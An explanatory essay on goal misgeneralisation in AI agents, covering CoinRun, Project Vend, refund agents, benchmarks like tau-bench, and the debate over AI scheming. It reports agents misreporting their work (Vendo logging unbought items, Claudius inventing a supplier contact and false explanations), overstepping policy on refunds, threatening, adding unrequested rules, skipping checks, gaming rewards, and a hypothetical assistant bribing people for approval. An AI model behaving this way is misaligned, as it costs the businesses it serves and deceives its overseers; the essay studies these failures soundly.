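One remedy is to train the agent in situations where the proxy and the goal differ. Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents did far better when just 2 per cent of training levels had the coin in a random place, and better still with more randomness. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level, and their agent learned to find coins everywhere. Their apple-collecting agent also behaved properly after training on games of 100 steps, which were long enough to include times without monsters.

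Developers can't easily tell in advance how much variety is enough. In a maze where Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese near the upper right corner, the agent kept using the location as a proxy until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. More importantly, developers have to know what to vary. Someone who thinks of moving the coin can fix CoinRun quickly. A drinks company that expects a holiday label can train its software on different labels, but it can hardly vary everything that has stayed the same so far. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned to book restaurants because its user had always liked to meet friends there. It was trained before the Covid-19 pandemic, when nobody would have thought to include a pandemic in the training.

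Minimax-regret training partly automates the search for such situations. Regret is the gap between what an agent earned in a level and what the best possible policy would have earned there:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the level. An adversary, which is a second program, looks for the levels where the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent trains on those. If it runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, the adversary serves up levels with the cheese elsewhere until that stops paying. Looking for high regret is better than looking for low reward, because an impossible level has a low reward for everybody and teaches nothing.

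Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal result of this procedure is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward under any mix of the available levels, however rare the telling levels are. This guarantee assumes a perfect adversary, so they also tested real training methods in three maze games, varying the share of telling levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent.

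Ordinary training on random levels taught the intended goal only when about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished it from the wrong one in two of the games, and about 1 per cent in the third. In one of the first two games, where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1 per cent. The most advanced method, when given the exact best possible reward, succeeded in all three games at every share above zero that was tested. But the exact figure is rarely available. When the same method had to estimate the best reward from the agent's own past results, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. In levels with few chests, the agent seldom opened many of them by luck, so the method underestimated the best possible reward and failed to detect the regret.

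This approach does not require anyone to identify the proxy beforehand, but it does require a simulator that can produce situations where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior, and a reward that is still correct in those situations. When the original training levels contained no such situations, the method worked only if the adversary could create some by editing the levels. A warehouse agent would need a simulator that can generate new packaging and a reliable record of which simulated cans were sellable, and building these would be most of the difficult work.

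Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that all fit the training data, instead of choosing a single goal, and handing a decision to a person when the models disagree. In the flight example, a system that kept both sets of weights would detect that they recommend different flights for the new pair. The right weights would have to be among its candidates, but it would not need to know in advance that night flights would matter. If Alice also cared about luggage and none of the candidates included it, they could all agree on the wrong flight. Shah and colleagues warn that the system may be far too cautious if it requires every candidate to agree, and that if it uses a weighted average instead, the result depends heavily on how plausible it initially rated each candidate. They do not test the proposal, which also relies on the agent asking for help while in use, and that raises other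 problems.

Feedback from a language model or another AI system might also help. Shah and colleagues discuss debate, in which two systems earn rewards for credibly pointing out flaws in each other's actions, and other schemes where models help evaluate models. Such an evaluator can read far more transcripts than a person can. But if it only judges behaviour in the original training situations, it can't tell the intended goal from the wrong one any better than other sources of reward can, because an agent with the wrong goal behaves perfectly there. To tell them apart, it has to come up with new situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour, or have some access to what goes on inside the agent. It also has to know the intended goal well enough to judge which behaviour is right.

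Looking inside the model has worked in at least one case. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of internal directions (patterns of activity in the network) that accompany broad misbehaviour. When the researchers removed these patterns throughout the further training, the rate of misaligned answers was zero instead of 27.7 per cent. Adding them to a model that had received no such training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. However, the researchers knew which misbehaviour they were looking for and could locate its traces before training began. If an agent had learned to prefer familiar labels to sellable cans, nobody would yet know to look for the problem.

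## Refunds, discounts and orders taken at their word

Suja Viswesan, vice president of software cybersecurity at IBM, described a customer service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own, according to DigitalToday. This looks like a plausible real-world case of an agent with the wrong goal. She attributed it to unexpected situations interacting with automated decisions, not to a technical defect.

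The story is barely more detailed than the one about the drinks manufacturer. DigitalToday does not identify the company or the software, report how many refunds the agent approved, or give a motive.

### Where the good review comes in

Another version of the story includes the agent's motive. In *How to tackle agentic drift and build trust at scale*, Amla (2026) writes that a customer talked an agent into a refund and then left a glowing public review. The agent associated the refund with the good result and began granting refunds more freely. Amla is a senior vice president at Kyndryl, an IT services company that belonged to IBM until 2021. This is probably the same case, but he doesn't name IBM or any other source, so it isn't certain. DigitalToday's short summary may have left the review out, or somebody may have added it later to explain the refunds.

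The two versions also differ on what the agent did wrong. In DigitalToday's version, the agent ignored the policy. Amla writes that the refunds violated company policy but that the agent "did not violate a rule", which makes sense only if nobody had given it the policy as a rule.

Mirza's *Agentic drift* describes a hypothetical agent that plans fibre-optic connections and has to find two separate routes between two places. After an update to the underlying model, the agent starts skipping the check that the routes are separate, because it can answer faster without it. A similar update could make a refund agent more generous overnight, without anyone reviewing the change.

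### How satisfaction can part from good service

The mechanism Amla describes is plausible, whether or not it operated in this case. To use invented numbers, suppose a customer complains about a $40 kettle that broke after the return period ended, and a satisfied customer is worth $30 to the company in future business.

| Response | Customers satisfied | Cost | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
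| Refuse politely | 20% | $0 | $6.00 |
| Send a spare part | 60% | $2 | $16.00 |
| Refund the price | 95% | $40 | −$11.50 |

If the agent only ever refuses or sends parts, satisfaction is a good proxy for what the company wants, since the spare part comes out ahead on both counts. The proxy fails once the agent discovers that it can also grant refunds outside the policy. Let $q$ be the share of customers that a response satisfies, $c$ its cost and $v$ the value of a satisfied customer. An agent that pursues satisfaction prefers the refund whenever $q_{\text{refund}} > q_{\text{part}}$, but the company prefers it only if

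$$v\,(q_{\text{refund}} - q_{\text{part}}) > c_{\text{refund}} - c_{\text{part}}.$$

Here the left side is $10.50 and the right side is $38. Refunds are the easiest way to raise satisfaction because somebody else pays for them.

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, so a single review could cause this only if it had some other way to affect the agent's later decisions. The company might have retrained the model on highly rated conversations, kept a record of outcomes for the agent to consult, or shown it a satisfaction score. Amla doesn't say which.

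Another, simpler explanation is that the agent was easy to persuade from the start and more customers began to try. The company could check this by replaying the same requests with and without the record of the review. If the agent grants the same number of refunds both times, the review did not influence its decisions. Neither account mentions such a test.

### Project Vend, phase one

Project Vend is a much better documented case of an agent that gave too much away. Andon Labs had already tested models on simulated vending machines, and in spring 2025 it helped Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, test one in a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic nicknamed the agent Claudius.

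The agent had instructions to make a profit by buying popular products from wholesalers and selling them, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The instructions also included the approximate capacity of the machine and the storeroom, and a rule against placing orders "excessively larger than this". The published excerpt doesn't mention discounts, refunds or a minimum price. The agent could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office chat system. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and, without the agent's knowledge, also played the wholesaler.

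Claudius did parts of the job well. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It also set up a pre-order service at an employee's suggestion and refused requests for harmful substances. But it lost money, mainly because it negotiated very badly.

Employees on Slack talked Claudius into giving them numerous discount codes. Others then used those discounts to argue down prices it had already quoted them. It gave some items away for free, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. The cubes had started as one employee's joke and become popular, and Claudius quoted prices for them without finding out what they cost. Its net worth fell most steeply when it bought a large batch of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

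Claudius also passed up a profitable sale when a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. The six cans cost $15 online, but Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a while, it told customers to pay into an account that it had made up.

One employee questioned the point of a 25 per cent staff discount when 99 per cent of the customers were staff, since it amounted to a price cut for nearly everyone. If the shop buys a snack for $2 and sells it for $2.40, it makes 40 cents. With the discount, the price falls to $1.80 and the shop loses 20 cents. Claudius called the employee's objection an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, apparently agreeing with the critic as readily as it agreed with customers. Within days it was offering the codes again.

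The agent had a stranger breakdown over two days. On 31 March it invented a conversation about restocking with a "Sarah" at Andon Labs, and when a real employee pointed out that she did not exist, it threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Then it noticed that it was April Fool's Day, recorded an imaginary meeting in which security explained its behaviour as a prank, and went back to work. This false explanation ended the trouble, although false explanations usually prolonged it in the simulated shops. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode.

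### Phase two and the "CEO"

Anthropic's December 2025 report on the second phase of *Project Vend* describes a shop that now had few loss-making weeks and had expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to offices in New York and London. Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had a system for tracking customers, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory list that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also send payment links to collect money before ordering. It still could not pay for anything itself, so a person saw every purchase.

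Anthropic also made Claudius follow procedures. It had to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them, which led to higher prices, longer waits and more realistic promises. Anthropic counts this among the most effective changes. A separate agent, Clothius, took over T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit.

The least successful addition was a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash that Anthropic set up as chief executive. Anthropic let it set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week. Cash announced that every financial decision needed its approval and that no price should leave a margin below 50 per cent. The number of discounts then fell by about 80 per cent, and the number of free items fell by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up the whole price of an item rather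 than part of it.

Anthropic has not given the figures needed to tell whether the shop gained by granting fewer discounts and more refunds. Suppose that, before Cash, the shop granted 100 discounts of 25 per cent and 10 full refunds on items of equal price, which together cost as much as 35 items. Afterwards it would grant 20 discounts and 30 refunds, for the same total cost. A rule about prices does not cover refunds, so the agents could be just as generous as before without breaking it.

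Cash, the shop's chief executive, turned down over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic points out that the two ran on the same underlying model and so had many of the same blind spots. When left alone overnight, they sometimes drifted from business into messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite Cash.

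The improvement is hard to attribute to any single change, because Anthropic kept adjusting the system's models, tools and instructions, with no clear boundary between the phases. Customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, which Anthropic acknowledges helped.

An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the chief executive's name, Claudius believed an employee who claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. When someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius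 announced that Mihir himself had become chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in.

### Was helpfulness to blame?

After the first phase, Anthropic speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests. After the second, it suspected that this training had caused many of the problems, and that the models made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

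This would fit the theory of learned goals. In an ordinary chat, the user making a request is usually also the person the assistant works for. Training on such chats therefore does little to favor the goal of serving that person over the goal of pleasing whoever is talking to the assistant. In a shop, the assistant works for the owner but talks to customers, and pleasing them often costs the owner money.

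But several of the mistakes have other possible causes. Claudius priced the tungsten cubes without looking up their cost, so it may not have known that it was losing money. In the onion case it did not know an obscure law. In the vote it believed a false claim, and a gullible agent will give things away even if it cares only about profit. Anthropic reports that better prompts reduced the unwise discounts, which suggests that instructions can override the tendency, whatever produced it. But better prompts would also have helped if the original instructions had said too little about discounts.

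A proper test would train two versions of one base model to the same level of business skill. One would get the usual helpfulness training, and the other would also learn from cases in which a customer's wishes conflict with the owner's. Both would then face the same scripted customers many times, with all costs visible to them. If the first version gave away much more, the difference in training would be the likely cause. Only a developer can easily run this experiment, and neither of Anthropic's reports includes such a test.

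An outsider could run a simpler test by asking the agent, before it grants a discount, to calculate whether the sale would still make a profit. If the agent correctly calculates a loss and grants the discount anyway, that would rule out ignorance of the loss as the explanation, but it wouldn't show that helpfulness training was responsible.

### The operator's later account

By June 2026 Andon Labs considered the problem more or less solved. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune that after six months the office vending machine was doing so well that it "started to become a bit boring" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He said that after a year he did not think humans could do much better.

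This is the operator's description, and the article gives no figures for sales, profits or discounts to support it. It also seems to conflict with Anthropic's account. Petersson put the installation roughly a year earlier, so his six months end around the time of the December report, in which Anthropic wrote that the agents still needed a lot of human support. Both could be right if Petersson meant the routine sale of snacks and Anthropic was thinking of the onions.

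By then, Andon Labs had opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden. In both, agents make the decisions and people do the physical work. Petersson admitted that they were messier than the vending machine, which remained one of the company's best businesses.

Fortune also ran its own test, in which about 25 editors and reporters asked an Andon Labs agent named Vendo to buy supplies for a conference and immediately tried to make it fail. Vendo refused to buy firearms and marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that claimed official approval. Claudius had accepted less convincing claims. But under dozens of simultaneous requests, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. One informal test proves little, but Vendo seemed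 better at spotting tricks than at keeping accurate records.

### Eighteen thousand cups of water

Claudius was too accommodating in negotiations, and Taco Bell's automated voice system also accepted an unreasonable request. According to TechTarget's *AI deployments gone wrong*, a customer at a US drive-through ordered 18,000 cups of water, and the system entered the order.

If that account is right, the system recognised the item and the number correctly and entered what the customer asked for, as an order-taker does. Whoever defined the job that way assumed a limit that was too obvious to mention. No customer wants 18,000 cups of water and no restaurant could fill them, so a human employee would take the order as a joke, or as a complaint about having to talk to a machine.

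This behaviour is over-literal, and it can occur without a wrong goal or a false belief about what the customer said. The system lacked either an order limit or a way to check what an order was for. The prank presumably did Taco Bell little harm beyond embarrassment, but it would be more serious if the same software also reordered cups based on sales.

TechTarget gives no date or location for the incident, and one viral story does not show how often such incidents happen. Taco Bell's parent company began testing the system in 2023, and its executives have since reported more than two million automated orders at 300 to 500 locations. TechTarget also describes a more ordinary problem, in which the system misinterpreted orders in noisy, busy places.

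The two kinds of error can look the same on a receipt. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), from the British accountancy body ICAEW, recalls social media stories about a McDonald's drive-through trial that produced bacon-topped ice cream and hundreds of chicken nuggets. McDonald's had run the trial with IBM since 2021, at roughly 100 locations, and ended it in July 2024. TechTarget reports that the system struggled with dialects and missed its accuracy targets. It may therefore have misheard the nugget order, whereas the water order was an accurate record of an absurd request. Better microphones might have prevented the first error but would not have prevented the second.

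### Why policies leave exceptions out

Writing down a limit on order size creates new errors, and the rules that correct those errors need correcting too. A cap of 20 cups per order would have stopped the prank, but it would also turn away a coach ordering drinks for 30 children and let through an order for 20 of everything on the menu.

The legal philosopher Hart (1961) discusses this problem in *The Concept of Law*, using the example of whether a rule that bans vehicles from a park covers a toy car with an electric motor. He gives two reasons why rules cannot settle such questions in advance. Rule-makers do not know every situation that will arise, and because they haven't thought about the toy car, they haven't decided whether quiet in the park or children's enjoyment matters more. The second reason is more fundamental, because even if they could foresee every situation, they would still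 have to make that choice.

A refund policy has the same gaps. "No refunds more than 30 days after purchase" doesn't account for a customer whose parcel took 35 days to arrive, one who spent the month in hospital, or one who bought a heater that the manufacturer has since recalled for catching fire. An agent that refuses all three has followed the policy exactly, but most companies would be unhappy with it. Human staff can handle such cases because they know roughly why the rule exists and can ask a supervisor.

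Customers can also exploit gaps in an agent's rules. The Next Web's *Why businesses need clearer limits before AI agents are authorized to act* gives an example from Chandoor, who has spent two decades in financial services. An agent may issue refunds of up to $50 without human review, so a user asks for ten refunds of $50 instead of one of $500. Each refund follows the rule, but together they defeat its purpose. Chandoor recommends considering the whole session when deciding whether a person should review it. A ten-item order that arrived smashed would produce the same pattern, so the pattern justifies a review but doesn't prove fraud.

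A company that gives its agent more discretion will satisfy the customer with the late parcel but will also pay out to more people like Anthropic's employees. Stricter rules reverse both effects. A company has to count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful refunds, because counting only the refunds would make the strictest agent look best.

### Measuring whether agents follow a policy

The standard test in this area is *τ-bench* (pronounced "tau-bench"), which Yao, Shinn, Razavi and colleagues published in 2024. It covers an online shop and an airline, and each task runs as follows:

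1. The agent receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or bookings.
2. A second language model plays the customer. It has hidden instructions about who it is and what it wants, and reveals them in conversation.
3. The agent talks to the customer, looks things up and makes any changes it considers right.
4. A program compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced, and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required.

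The test therefore scores what the agent did, regardless of how polite it was. An agent fails if it grants a forbidden refund, even if it explained the refund policy well.

Yao and colleagues also measured consistency, because a company needs the same request to get the same answer every time. They ran each task repeatedly and calculated how often $k$ runs in a row would all succeed. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the estimate is

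$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which they then average over all tasks. With three successes in four runs, the ordinary success rate is 75 per cent. Of the six possible pairs of runs, only three consist of two successes, so $\text{pass}^2$ is 50 per cent.

GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, completed about 61 per cent of the shop tasks and 35 per cent of the airline tasks. Its chance of completing the same shop task in all of eight attempts was below 25 per cent. Inconsistency is a particular problem for refunds because a customer who is refused can start a new chat. If an agent correctly refuses a refund 90 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, a customer who tries eight times has a 57 per cent chance of getting the refund at least once.

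Scores have risen a lot since then. *τ²-bench*, a 2025 successor, adds a telephone company whose customers must change settings on their own phones with the agent's guidance. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 solved 96.7 per cent of these tasks; two months earlier, no model had exceeded 49 per cent. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 99.3 per cent of the telephone tasks and 91.9 per cent of the shop tasks.

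These are the developers' own figures, and they are averages over single attempts. Two agents that both average 91.9 per cent can differ widely in consistency. An agent that always fails the same 8 per cent of tasks will get the other 92 per cent right on all eight of eight attempts. If its failures are instead spread evenly over all tasks, it will get only about 51 per cent of them right all eight times. The first agent is much easier to manage, because the company can identify the tasks it fails and send them to a person.

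The scoring has also had flaws. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that did nothing would pass 38 per cent of the original airline tasks, slightly more than GPT-4o. In many of those tasks the right response was to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, so the program scored silence the same as a well-judged refusal. The simulated customers are also fairly undemanding because they follow a script, whereas Anthropic's employees spent months thinking up new ways to get free things.

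Even when a program is correct, somebody has to decide what counts as correct handling, and that decision raises Hart's problem. When Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described an airline task in which a distressed customer wanted to change a flight booked in basic economy, the cheapest class. The policy did not allow changes to basic economy flights, so the expected answer was to refuse. But the policy did allow passengers to move to a higher class, where flights could be changed, so the model proposed an upgrade followed by the change. This counted as a failure on the benchmark, but Anthropic presented it as legitimate, insightful problem-solving. We can't tell from the written policy whether an airline would be glad to sell the upgrade or would see a loophole that it had meant to close.

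## Telling a wrong goal from a wrong belief or a bad instruction

An agent may grant too many refunds because it has a false belief, a bad instruction or a wrong goal. Depending on the cause, the company may need to correct a fact, rewrite the instruction or change the model. The cause is rarely clear from the refunds alone. Four checks help to identify it, but they require a copy of the agent that can replay the incident without sending real orders or payments.

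1. Correct the fact that the agent seems to have wrong, and replay the incident. If the behaviour stops, the cause was probably a misreading.
2. If it continues, score the behaviour by the written objective. A high score points to misspecification. If the instruction merely permitted the behaviour and its author had plainly assumed an exception, the agent was over-literal.
3. If the score is low, create situations in which the intended goal and a suspected proxy call for different actions. An agent that competently follows the proxy has probably misgeneralised its goal.
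4. If the agent advances neither, it is a capability failure.

### Running the checks

The correction in the first check should change only one fact. For example, the drinks company could enter the true number of sellable cans by hand and leave the holiday label unknown. If the software only had a wrong count, it would then stop ordering. If it had learned to keep the warehouse full of familiar labels, it would continue. Adding the holiday design to the list of known labels would be a worse test, because it would correct the count and also make the label familiar, so orders could return to normal under either explanation.

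A correction given to a language model can easily contain an instruction. If someone writes "the goods arrive this evening, so stop emailing the supplier" and the emails stop, it's unclear whether the model stopped because of the fact or the instruction.

For the second check, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, suggests looking at how much reward the agent gets. An agent that exploits a misspecified reward gets a lot of it, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal gets little. This is harder to apply to a language-model agent, which has at least two written objectives, the operator's instructions and the reward that the developer used in training. A company that rents a model can check only its own instructions, and even insiders may be unsure about the training. *Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah, Varma and colleagues, discusses shoplifting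 advice given by InstructGPT. One of the model's creators told the researchers that raters had probably been inconsistent, with some preferring informative answers to harmful questions and others not. The researchers still could not say whether the advice came from a wrong goal or a wrong reward.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show how to do the third and fourth checks with numbers. They first confirmed that their maze agents were competent by checking that they did well in levels where the proxy and the true goal coincided. They then scored each agent on both in levels where the two diverged. Low scores on both would have pointed to incompetence, but agents that did badly on the true goal tended to do well on the proxy, even though the researchers had never used the proxy score in training.

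These categories can overlap. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that set their own targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. It argues that correcting false beliefs about what is reachable reduces both incompetent behaviour and the pursuit of bad targets. Making these estimates takes skill, and an agent that makes them better rejects more bad targets. A successful first check therefore identifies a repair that works, but something else may also have been wrong.

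### Five cases

Nobody has published all four checks for any of the business cases, so these diagnoses rest on what is public.

| Case | Likeliest diagnosis | Evidence for it | Missing fact that could overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday drinks labels | Misreading inside a fixed reorder rule | The system did not recognise the labels and kept ordering. A false stock figure would be enough to cause this. | The stock figure at the time. If it already included the new cans, a miscount cannot explain the orders. |
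| FBI report | Misreading, then capability failure | The agent called the $2 fee a crime only after wrongly concluding that it had closed the business. Its last messages made no sense. | The result of a replay in which someone tells the agent that the business is still open. If it still reports the fee, the false belief was not the cause. |
| Refund agent | Misspecification, with low confidence | In Amla's version, the refunds broke company policy but no rule, and a good review followed the first one. | The agent's instructions and the feedback it received. If they penalised such refunds, the objective was not at fault. |
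| Project Vend discounts | Possibly goal misgeneralisation, with pleasing customers as the proxy | The agent had instructions to make a profit. It agreed that the staff discount made little sense, then offered discount codes again within days. | Whether it knew which sales lost money, and what its training had rewarded. |
| CoinRun | Goal misgeneralisation | Only the coin earned points. The agent skilfully passed the obstacles and ran past the coin. | Whether the agent could recognise a coin away from the wall. If not, the failure was partly one of perception. |

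As reported, the label case can be explained at least as well by a fixed rule acting on a misread input as by a misgeneralised goal. A correct reorder rule given a false stock figure would produce everything described. The published account doesn't support any of the further assumptions that a misgeneralised goal requires: that the system learned from training which cans to keep in stock, that its training objective was correct, and that it would have kept ordering even with an accurate count.

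In the FBI case, the simulation automatically sent the agent a message to continue its mission. This repeated the instruction but did not correct the agent's false belief, so the run never included anything like the first check.

CoinRun is the best-supported of the five cases, but Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent trained with the coin in a fixed place might not recognise it elsewhere. Shah and colleagues require that an agent could quickly learn the intended task in the new setting, which would help rule this out. Agents trained with 2 per cent of coins in random places show that such networks can learn to find coins anywhere. But they trained that way from the start, so they are only indirect evidence about the agents that didn't.

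### "It did exactly what it was told"

People often say this about failed systems. It is true of Taco Bell's ordering system, if the story about the 18,000 cups of water is accurate.

The phrase only partly describes what happened at the invented drinks company whose software missed every holiday can, because it leaves out the false stock figure. On the fifth evening, the software correctly calculated an order of 100,000 cans from a recorded stock of zero, but the warehouse already held 200,000. With the true figure, the same formula would have given an order of zero.

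One way to test the phrase is to put the true facts into the instruction and check whether it still calls for the same action. It does for the water order but not for the can order.

The phrase is false of CoinRun, where the reward was for reaching the coin, and of the Project Vend agent, which was told to make a profit. A manager who believes the phrase will probably rewrite the instruction. But if the drinks company lowered its target from 100,000 to 80,000 cans, the software would still fail to count the holiday cans.

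### Is a wrong goal just a shortcut?

Researchers disagree about whether it helps to talk about goals at all. Those who think it does argue that a wrong goal is more dangerous in a more capable agent. Langosco and colleagues point out that a competent agent can use its abilities to bring about outcomes that an incompetent agent's accidents never would.

Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary programming assistant. Its developers reward it when human programmers accept its code, and it learns to pursue clicks on the "merge" button rather than useful code. While its abilities are limited, writing useful code is the best way to get clicks, so nobody notices the difference. Once it is capable enough, it steals money and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues consider the story implausible as written, but know of no technical reason why a catastrophe of this sort couldn't happen.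 Greater ability would probably correct a misreading, but it makes this failure worse.

However, two papers from 2020 had already described much of the same pattern without relying on goals. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on data similar to the training data but fails under other conditions. In its simplest example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. The stars are always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons in the other two corners. Shape, size and position would all give the right answers, and the network learns position. When position no longer indicates the shape, the network does no better than random guessing. In another example, a system that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to identify the hospital that took them, for example from a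 metal token in the picture, and relied on that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

On this account, "run right" is a shortcut for "reach the coin". Geirhos and colleagues also note that such systems generalise to new situations, but in an unintended direction. That is much of what "competent pursuit of the wrong goal" means.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain why training doesn't prevent this. Developers usually judge a model $f$ by its average error on data like the training data,

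$$\mathcal{R}(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big],$$

where $X$ is an input, $Y$ is the right answer and $\ell$ is the penalty for the model's answer. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many models with almost equally low $\mathcal{R}$. These models can still behave very differently in use, and the procedure has no way of choosing the right one.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data favour the wrong feature. For example, some photographs of skin lesions included ink marks that doctors had drawn around the ones they thought were cancerous. A model has to use the ink to get the best possible score on such data, even though the ink won't be there when the model makes its own diagnoses. To detect underspecification, they train the same model several times and change only arbitrary settings such as the random seed,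 the number that determines its starting weights. Then they give every version a stress test, a set of inputs designed to reveal what each one relies on. They found that versions with the same ordinary score could differ substantially in these tests, in fields including medical imaging and language processing.

A drinks company could cheaply train its label checker five times, with a different random seed each time, and show every version the holiday can before the holiday. If two accept it and three reject it, the outcome depends on chance. If all five reject it, the cause could be the data or a preference built into the network. CoinRun agents ran to the right whichever seed the researchers used, although the training data fit both goals, reaching the coin and reaching the wall, equally well.

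The older terms describe classifiers well but are less useful for agents, because they group together failures that need different fixes. For example, Geirhos and colleagues apply the term "shortcut learning" to a Tetris program that paused the game forever to avoid losing. That program exploited a bad scoring rule, so its developers should change the rule, but CoinRun's scoring rule was correct, so its developers should change the levels.

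The newer term does not clearly separate wrong goals from wrong beliefs in classifiers. Shah and colleagues say that a system can count as having the goal of "detecting rulers" if it labels skin lesions as malignant when there is a ruler in the photograph. It would be just as accurate to say that the system falsely believes lesions next to rulers are malignant. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, because the system only outputs a label. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that skill and goals are hard to separate in systems that learn from labelled examples. They say this is easier with agents, where skill roughly means understanding how the environment works and a goal is what the agent tries to achieve in it.

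An agent with a goal, unlike one with a simple habit, will find another method when it can no longer use the first. Project Vend may be an example. When the new chief executive cut discounts by about 80 per cent, refunds tripled. But a habit of agreeing to whatever customers request would have had the same effect, so the figures don't establish that the agent was pursuing a goal.

### What a frog snaps at

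Belrose and Pope (2024) raise a more fundamental objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They argue mainly against the fear that future AI systems will scheme, meaning they will behave well in training while secretly planning to gain power. One argument for this fear is that far more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, so training will probably produce a schemer.

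They reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits, and one network learned to add them from only 992 examples, even though almost every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers for other pairs. The function a network learns is evidently not a random pick from all the functions that fit its training examples.

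Belrose and Pope then question whether there is a goal to find. Goal realism, as they call it, holds that a system has a goal in a "slot" that is separate from its skills, and that this goal explains what the system does. They prefer goal reductionism, which holds that a system learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that "goal" is a label people apply to the resulting pattern. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where the dots are usually flies, both aims feed the frog equally well. Belrose and Pope think the question has no precise answer and that frogs could evolve without one, because evolution only had to produce frogs that behave the right way in situations they are likely to meet.

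The drinks software raises the same puzzle. Until the holiday, "count sellable cans" and "count familiar labels" led to the same orders. Belrose and Pope could say that there was no hidden fact about which of the two the software was doing. But the company still needs to know what will happen when the label changes. Belrose and Pope accept that goals can differ only if behaviour would differ in some possible situation. The third check is a search for such a situation, so their objection doesn't apply to it. Shah and colleagues don't require an internal goal either, so their view is closer to Belrose and Pope's than the dispute suggests.

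The objection applies more strongly to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, which does discuss internally represented goals. They say a system has such a goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours. They take no firm position on how far existing networks do this, but expect it to become much more common. Belrose and Pope doubt that even an explicit internal objective would tell us much. They imagine a hospital program that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Given enough plans to choose from, it might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It would pick that plan because of quirks in its lawsuit predictor, not because it was scheming to prevent lawsuits.

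One commenter on the essay argues that a proper counting argument gives simpler possibilities more weight. Such an argument correctly predicts that networks learn to add, and it can still predict that they will learn unwanted goals. Another commenter defends the essay by citing CoinRun. When the coin was placed at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents learned to look for it, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels. This is good evidence that training favours simple rules, but not that the simple rule is usually the intended one, since "run right" was simple too.

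Belrose later described the section on goal realism as "an argument in the alternative", needed only for readers who still accept some version of the counting argument. So the essay's case against scheming doesn't depend on rejecting goal realism. That case also has little bearing on an agent that hands out discounts, which involves no secret plan. How often ordinary goal misgeneralisation happens is a separate question, and Shah and colleagues admit that it can't be answered from their examples, because they designed many of them to produce the effect.

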